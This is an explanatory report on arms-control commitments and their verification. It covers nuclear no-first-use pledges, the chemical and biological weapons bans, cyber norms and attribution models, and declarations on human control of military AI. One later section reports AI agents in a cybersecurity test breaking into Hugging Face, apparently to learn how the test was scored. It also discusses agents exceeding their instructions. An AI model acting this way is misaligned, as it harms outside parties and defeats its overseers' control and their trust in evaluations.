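Opponents of an American pledge worry most about allies that, like Japan, rely on the possibility of American first use. If such an ally lost confidence in American protection, it might want its own bomb. Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021) argues that an American pledge would divide NATO because Britain and France have not made one. When President Barack Obama considered a pledge in 2016, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France reportedly objected, and he did not make it. Opponents also credit vague American threats with helping to deter Iraq from using chemical weapons in 1991.

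Much of the dispute over a US no-first-use pledge is about whether Russia and China would believe it, since a pledge they doubted could not calm their commanders in a crisis. Findings by Talmadge and colleagues suggest that neither country would believe it, because the United States has hostile relations with both and ample means of striking first.

Some supporters accept this and also want the forces changed. The National Institute for Public Policy quotes James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, and the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who would prefer to eliminate America's silo-based missiles. They regard these as mainly first-use weapons, because an enemy attack could destroy them before they could be launched in retaliation. Scrapping them would be a much stronger signal than a declaration because it would give up weapons, although the United States could still strike first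 with missiles from submarines.

### The Budapest Memorandum

No state has broken a no-first-use pledge, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Russia has broken a different kind of promise made in the nuclear age, and the consequences show how one breach can damage later assurances.

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and by mid-1996 had sent the last warheads to Russia.

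The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine "assurances" rather than guarantees. The signatories agreed to consult if questions arose about the commitments, and to turn to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. President Vladimir Putin argued that year that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, and that Russia had promised this state nothing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine, but they sent it far more military aid than the memorandum required.

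In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the memorandum in refusing any substitute for NATO membership. A year later President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to stop seeking membership, but only in return for legally binding guarantees modelled on NATO's mutual defence clause. Russia's breach had made Ukraine demand much more from every government, including the two that had kept their word. Other countries choosing between a nuclear programme and a written assurance may also decide that the assurance is not enough.

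### Nuclear declarations in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but by December it was still waiting for an official American response, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

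The Pentagon is also revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a plan to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which American survival was not at stake.

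The same review would reportedly put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can be used. China and Russia might then have less reason to fear a disarming first strike but more reason to expect a limited first strike. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, says the aim is to make adversaries more reluctant to use their own regional nuclear weapons.

France, which has never renounced first use, has become less open about its forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced France would enlarge its arsenal and might temporarily station nuclear-capable aircraft in allied countries. France had previously said it had fewer than 300 warheads, but Macron said it would no longer publish a figure.

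## How did the chemical weapons ban become checkable?

For most of the twentieth century, the main ban on chemical weapons covered only their use, so it was as hard to check as a nuclear no-first-use pledge. Governments took almost seventy years to agree on a treaty that banned the weapons themselves, which inspectors could look for.

### The Geneva Protocol

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. They could still develop, make and stockpile both, and the Protocol did not provide for verification. One difficulty was that the same industry made poison gas, dyes and medicines. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes how negotiators discovered this dual-use problem in the 1920s, when a large chemical industry was a mark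 of national power.

Many governments narrowed the Protocol further when they ratified it. Under France's reservation of May 1926, the Protocol bound France only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concludes that such reservations turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. A government that wanted to be able to retaliate had to keep gas ready, so a rival that discovered the stockpile could not tell whether the government intended to use gas only in retaliation.

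### Why gas stayed off Europe's battlefields

Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas by the middle of the Second World War, but none used it in battle. Each had reason to fear retaliation. President Franklin Roosevelt announced in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would reply in kind. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers told him the Allies probably had it too. When Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study gas attacks on Germany, they advised against them, partly because Germany might respond by gassing British cities.

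The armed forces were also poorly prepared for chemical war and unenthusiastic about it. Gas depends on the wind, and it slows an army that advances over ground its own gas has just contaminated. The German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. These drawbacks help explain why few commanders pressed for gas, but they would not have stopped a desperate government. In 1940 Britain planned to use mustard gas against German troops if they landed, although it had very little of the gas.

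That plan also counts against the idea that a moral taboo prevented gas warfare, as does the Nazi government's mass murder of people with gas in its camps. The best evidence for a taboo is that Roosevelt, who detested gas, reportedly refused to let American forces use it on the Japanese garrison of Iwo Jima in 1945, when Japan could have done little to retaliate. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol, so he was not simply obeying the law.

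Governments did use gas against victims who could not retaliate. Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936. Japan used gas in China. Iraq, another party to the Protocol, attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and then nerve agents between 1983 and 1988. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the war, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. Halabja was in Iraq, and NTI notes that the Protocol implicitly excludes internal conflicts.

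Fear of retaliation fits this record better than the other explanations, though it cannot explain Roosevelt's refusal. The Protocol worked mainly between countries that could gas each other and gave little protection to anyone else.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Iraq's attacks made a stronger treaty more urgent. The United States had proposed short-notice inspections in 1984. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, but it accepted the idea in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev, which made a stronger treaty possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It set up the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states.

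Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains that under this wording the ban applies whatever another country does, and that most parties to the Protocol have withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting it. Since no member may retaliate with gas, none has a lawful reason to keep any. An inspector who finds a hidden stockpile has therefore found a violation, and does not need to guess what its owner planned to do.

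Each member has to declare its weapons, the plants that made them, and the parts of its civilian industry that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors count and seal the declared weapons and watch their destruction.

Civilian chemicals are harder to police because many can kill. The Convention addresses this with the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The criterion also covers substances that the negotiators had never heard of. In February 2026, five European governments said that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei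 Navalny. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

Inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles something poisonous, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to focus inspections. A chemical can be illegal as a weapon even if it is on none of them.

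| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful uses | Sites open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Very few, mainly research and medicine | Declared facilities; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | Some, in moderate amounts | For most of these chemicals, plants that make, process or use over 10 tonnes a year |
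| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Many, including plastics | Plants that make over 200 tonnes a year |

On a routine visit, inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration, and may take samples to check for scheduled chemicals it should not have. A company that secretly diverted part of its output would have to falsify its records and clean any traces from its pipes. A government could avoid these visits altogether by building a separate plant and not declaring it.

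### The inspection that nobody requests

Any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused government cannot refuse, although it can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

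In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. Nobody else did either, and the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent. A government that names a suspect building reveals something about its intelligence sources. If the suspect empties the building before inspectors arrive, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect looks innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. The Convention itself encourages members to treat challenge inspections as a last resort, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

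In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why Washington did not send inspectors if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them, a question raised by Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International. Part of the answer may be that OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three, a research centre in Damascus, in November 2017 and reported no violation. The challenge inspection procedure may still deter some cheating, but governments have less reason to fear it because it has gone unused since 1997.

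### The declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes. Almost all of it belonged to Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States originally had ten years to finish and took 26.

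This was a much stronger signal than any nuclear no-first-use pledge, because the two countries gave up the means of breaking their promise and let foreigners watch. But the figure covers only what governments chose to declare. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) reported that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the Convention, and that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria were suspected of keeping undeclared stocks.

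### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. President Barack Obama had earlier called the use of chemical weapons a red line. Under a plan brokered by the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Convention that September and declared its arsenal. Ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014 to be destroyed, and inspectors later confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

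The inspectors soon found problems with the declaration. For example, samples from a military research site contained traces of nerve-agent chemicals that Syria had not declared there. The government had amended its declaration 17 times by 2021, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Arab politics. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 disputed issues since 2014, of which Syria had resolved only seven. Other governments therefore knew for a decade that they could not rely on the declaration, but they did not know how much Assad had kept or where it was.

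Inspectors found the weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to UN Geneva (2026), these included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) places the bombs in the Convention's category for unfilled munitions and related equipment, so finding them did not account for any missing nerve agent. Syria's state news agency reports that inspectors identified more suspect equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

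The search is far from over, because the OPCW has information about more than 100 sites that may have been part of the programme, besides the 26 Syria declared. Items can also disappear even when the government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but the area was too dangerous to visit. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026) that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration ever to be possible.

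### Detection without much punishment

Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Convention, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. Investigators became good at establishing what had happened. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up a team to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never formally charged a member with using chemical weapons until then. The team's fifth report, in January 2026, concerned a cylinder that a helicopter had dropped on Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier.

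Punishment was slow and mild by comparison. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* sets out the steps. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Al-Lataminah attacks, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the OPCW's members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Members restored the rights in July 2026 to recognise the new government's cooperation, although 19 of the 26 disputed issues were still open.

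Harsher penalties had to come from outside the OPCW. The United States launched air strikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma. The UN Security Council could have imposed sanctions, but Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto, which it used in 2017 to end an earlier investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The Arms Control Association recommended in 2021 that the Convention's members set out in advance which rights a violator would lose. Governments already knew what Syria had done but disagreed about whether to act, so better detection would not have solved this problem.

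Russia showed that a powerful member can withstand the consequences of a breach. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess died in July 2018 after her partner found a perfume bottle that still contained the poison.

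Chemical analysis identified the Novichok within days, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the result. The analysis could not identify the people who had used the poison, so Britain also needed detectives and intelligence. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have ordered the attack (Holden, 2025, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*). The inquiry also found that the poison came from Russia and that both poisonings probably involved the same batch (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). Russia denied responsibility. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the Convention's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1, but Russia kept its membership and its vote.

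Outside Syria, the OPCW has no standing power to identify who used chemical weapons. Its experts have confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare, but they have no mandate to say who used it. They also cannot investigate on their own initiative reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

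Biological weapons show what can happen when governments ban possession but do not check it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to America in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret.

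The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in all. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. By then a defector had revealed much of the programme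 to Britain.

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme quickly. The fermenters that grow anthrax can also produce vaccines, and a country does not need a large stockpile, because it can grow a new supply from a small sample. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Still, without inspections, the large and illegal Soviet programme ran for nearly two decades under cover of the treaty.

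### What AI shares with chemical weapons

Chemical weapons became checkable because armies needed tonnes of them, factories had to make them, and they left traces. The closest parallel in AI is to the factories, because training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal partly from the campaign group PauseAI, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for limiting this computing power, which it targets because it is measurable. Unlike the recipe for sarin, however, AI training methods keep changing. The proposal acknowledges that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed limit would soon become outdated.

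AI has no good equivalent of the chemical stockpile. A finished model is a set of files that fits on a few storage drives, so a government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Russia could not copy the 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent it destroyed. In this respect a model is closer to anthrax, which can be regrown from a single hidden vial.

The use of AI may also leave no physical trace. Investigators found evidence of nerve agents in Syrian soil and on a door handle in Salisbury. But if software, rather than an officer, chose the target of an air strike, the evidence would be in computer records that the attacker controls. Proposals for checking AI therefore tend to focus on chips and tamper-resistant records.

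The general purpose criterion would be useful in an AI treaty because a ban defined by purpose would also cover systems not yet invented. Checking the purpose would be much harder for AI than for chemicals. A chemical inspector can often infer it from the type and amount of a substance, because no civilian industry needs a tonne of sarin. But a data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next, and the work may look identical from outside.

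## Have cyber norms restrained anyone?

There is no cyber equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments have agreed on some voluntary norms, and a few pairs of states have exchanged pledges, but it is hard to find a government that wanted to make a cyberattack but held back because a norm forbade it. The most likely exception is China, which promised in 2015 to stop stealing American companies' secrets. Intrusions fell around that time, but the fall began a year before the promise, and the United States was threatening sanctions.

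### The eleven norms

In June 2015 experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes them as voluntary and non-binding.

Eight of the norms cover what governments should do: cooperate on security, help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep digital supply chains secure, encourage people to report software flaws, and consider all the evidence about an incident and the difficulty of attributing it. Under the other three, governments should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, harm another country's emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with break-ins), or attack its critical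 infrastructure.

The infrastructure norm, which the United States had promoted, covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public. But it applies only to activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what the law forbids. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published a position on the question. The norm also does not mention spying, or breaking into a power company's network and keeping access for later use.

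The General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by the 2015 report. The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, though two UN groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2026 a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, it has inherited all eleven norms and a consensus rule that in effect gives every state a veto. It has also inherited the main disagreement of the past two decades, between governments that want to put the existing norms into practice and those that want new binding rules. Russia again pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

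Member states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, and the objecting state did not have to give a reason. EU Cyber Direct expects modest results from the first five-year cycle, such as turning a directory of national contacts into a working tool for crises. Two smaller groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

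### The Obama-Xi pledge

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and ministerial talks on cybercrime. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China that summer.

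The United States had spent more than a year increasing the penalties for commercial theft. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. In late August American newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies were close, and about two weeks before the summit Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

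In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years, but 13 of the groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had detected an attempt on an American company the day after the summit.

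FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. The American charges against the army officers and the embarrassment of public reports exposing Chinese hacking groups might also have contributed. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and attacking corruption, which probably reduced freelance hacking by soldiers. Much of the hacking then moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have been due to better concealment, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected.

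China made a similar pledge to Britain in October 2015, and the G20 leaders endorsed the principle in November. But in late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of its agreement with the United States. That December the US Justice Department charged two men with stealing secrets from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

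By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Chinese exports already faced American tariffs. A threat of economic punishment restrains a government only while it can avoid the punishment by behaving well. The timing suggests that the pledge depended more on the wider relationship and the threat of sanctions than on any new belief that commercial theft was wrong.

### Attacks on infrastructure

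The General Assembly endorsed the 2015 norms on 23 December that year. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with both attacks. Russia, which had sent an expert to the group that wrote the norms, denied involvement.

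The same officers faced charges over NotPetya, malicious software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It permanently scrambled data on computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

The infrastructure norm leaves out intrusions that prepare for an attack but have not yet caused damage. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or war. China denied responsibility. Even if the agencies were right, the group had not yet damaged or impaired anything, so China could argue that it had kept to the norm. The United States may have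 done something similar, since the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that it had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

Defenders of norms reply that governments need a stated standard before they can name an offender, justify sanctions or build a coalition. The United States made this argument, among others, in 2015, when Secretary of State John Kerry called for broad agreement on "where to draw the line between responsible and irresponsible behavior", as Just Security reported. The UN experts also wrote that norms let other countries assess a state's activities and intentions.

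In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, partly over NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. A shared standard probably helped these governments act together, although they might have condemned a $10 billion attack without one. The penalties did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine's grid again in 2022, after its full-scale invasion. The norms may have prevented some attacks, and nobody can count those that governments considered and rejected, but there is little sign of restraint in the known cases.

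### Attribution

Investigators attribute an attack by looking at its targets, the servers it came from, and the language and style of the malicious code. They then have to connect the computers to people, and the people to a government. An attacker can fake much of this evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three kinds of mistake:

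- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for broken centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant. The cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm.
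- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had been simulating a Russian attack.

Doubt about attribution weakens threats because a state may expect to escape punishment. Suppose stolen designs are worth 10 units to a state and sanctions would cost it 15. If the victim has a 50% chance of identifying the thief, the expected penalty is 7.5, so the theft is worth the risk.

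The difficulty of identifying attackers also weakens promises, because a government can deny breaking one and may be blamed for someone else's attack even if it keeps one. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. If North Korea had promised not to interfere with the Games, it would have struggled to prove that it had kept its promise.

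### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues built a model in which several potential attackers face one defender. The defender sees only a signal, such as the style of the code, which may point to the wrong country.

An attacker gains *x* from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It therefore attacks when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender gains *y* by retaliating but loses 1 if it hits an innocent country. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − *β*) on average, so the defender retaliates only when *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, for example, it has to be more than 75% sure.

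*β* depends on both the signal and how often each country attacks. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others can then attack more often themselves. A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy may therefore encourage the others to attack.

This can make better detection harmful. In one of the paper's hypotheticals, Iran is defending against Israel and Saudi Arabia, which are equally likely to get a chance to attack. Iran must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. It then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

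| Source of the attack | Undetected | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. The threat of retaliation deters the rest. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, just high enough for Iran to retaliate, and an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

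After the improvement, if both countries kept attacking at the same rates, an attack that looked Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi. Iran therefore stops retaliating against these attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks lower the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against those too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran deters neither country even though it detects more attacks.

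Stronger evidence can encourage attacks even when there is only one suspect. For example, American investigators might discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but be able to find it in only some North Korean attacks. When they did not find it, they would become less sure that North Korea was responsible, or that there had been an attack at all. North Korea could then expect to escape retaliation more often, so in the paper's example it attacks in a third of cases instead of a quarter.

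In the model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender, as does detecting more attacks whose origin is clear. The defender also does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three economists advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it is not.

The model assumes that a defender who knows the culprit will want to retaliate. Real governments are often more timid. The United States was confident that Russia was behind NotPetya, yet it took almost eight months to say so publicly and then imposed fairly mild sanctions. Better attribution would not have changed much in that case.

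### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No government had directed the break-in. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated it, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Attribution used to be nearly complete once investigators traced an attack to an organisation, because someone there had presumably decided to launch it. If an AI agent carried out the attack, investigators could identify the right company, or even military unit, and still not know whether any person had intended it.

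The UN norms fit such cases badly. Under them, a government should not "conduct or knowingly support" attacks on infrastructure or "knowingly allow" wrongful acts from its territory. A government that had lost control of an agent, or had never heard of it, could truthfully say it had done neither. EU Cyber Direct argues more broadly that AI autonomy strains norms written for conduct that people direct. A more useful norm here would be a less prominent one, that states should respond when another country requests help in stopping malicious activity from their territory.

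Stray agents would also give governments a new way to deny responsibility for attacks. If a rival government had ordered 16 of the last 20 intrusions of a certain type, a victim would be 80% sure that the rival had ordered the next one. If stray agents then caused five more such intrusions, the victim's confidence would drop to 64%, and a victim that needed to be 75% sure would no longer retaliate. The rival could then attack more freely and call each attack an accident. AI may also add human suspects. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that several governments warned at the UN session in July that AI lowers the barrier for attackers with few resources.

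### Minutes to judge intent

Investigators took months or years to assign blame for the attacks on Ukraine's grid, but leaders might have only minutes if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) presents proposals for such a crisis from two participants in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened the dialogue since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes it as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust".

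The American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, proposed that only humans be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The Chinese author, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wanted explicit red lines against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

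These rules would stop a government from deliberately delegating such attacks to a machine. They would do less to stop an agent that malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, because nobody would have authorised the attack. Jiang therefore also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

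Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military hotline in February 2023, after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not talk to Washington until their top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, but it would face the same delays unless Beijing let junior officials answer it.

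The other government also has to believe the caller. A government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident, so the claim alone would not be convincing. The caller could make it more convincing by shutting the agent down and handing over its records. But those records might reveal how the agent got into the network, and few governments would want to give a rival that information in the middle of a crisis.

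## What have governments promised about human control of military AI?

Governments have issued several declarations about human control of military AI, but none is a treaty. The most demanding comes from three countries and covers only nuclear weapons. The newest is the understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, which the public knows about mainly from an American official's television interview.

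| Date | Declaration | Parties | Operative words | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Statement on nuclear decisions | Britain, France, United States | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political |
| January 2023 (first version 2012) | Directive 3000.09 | United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal Pentagon policy |
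| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Use within "a responsible human chain of command and control" | Political |
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, without China or Russia | Repeats the 2022 nuclear wording | Political |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement | United States, China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political, with no signed text |
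| February 2026 | A Coruña summit declaration | 35 states, without the United States, China or Russia | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Political |
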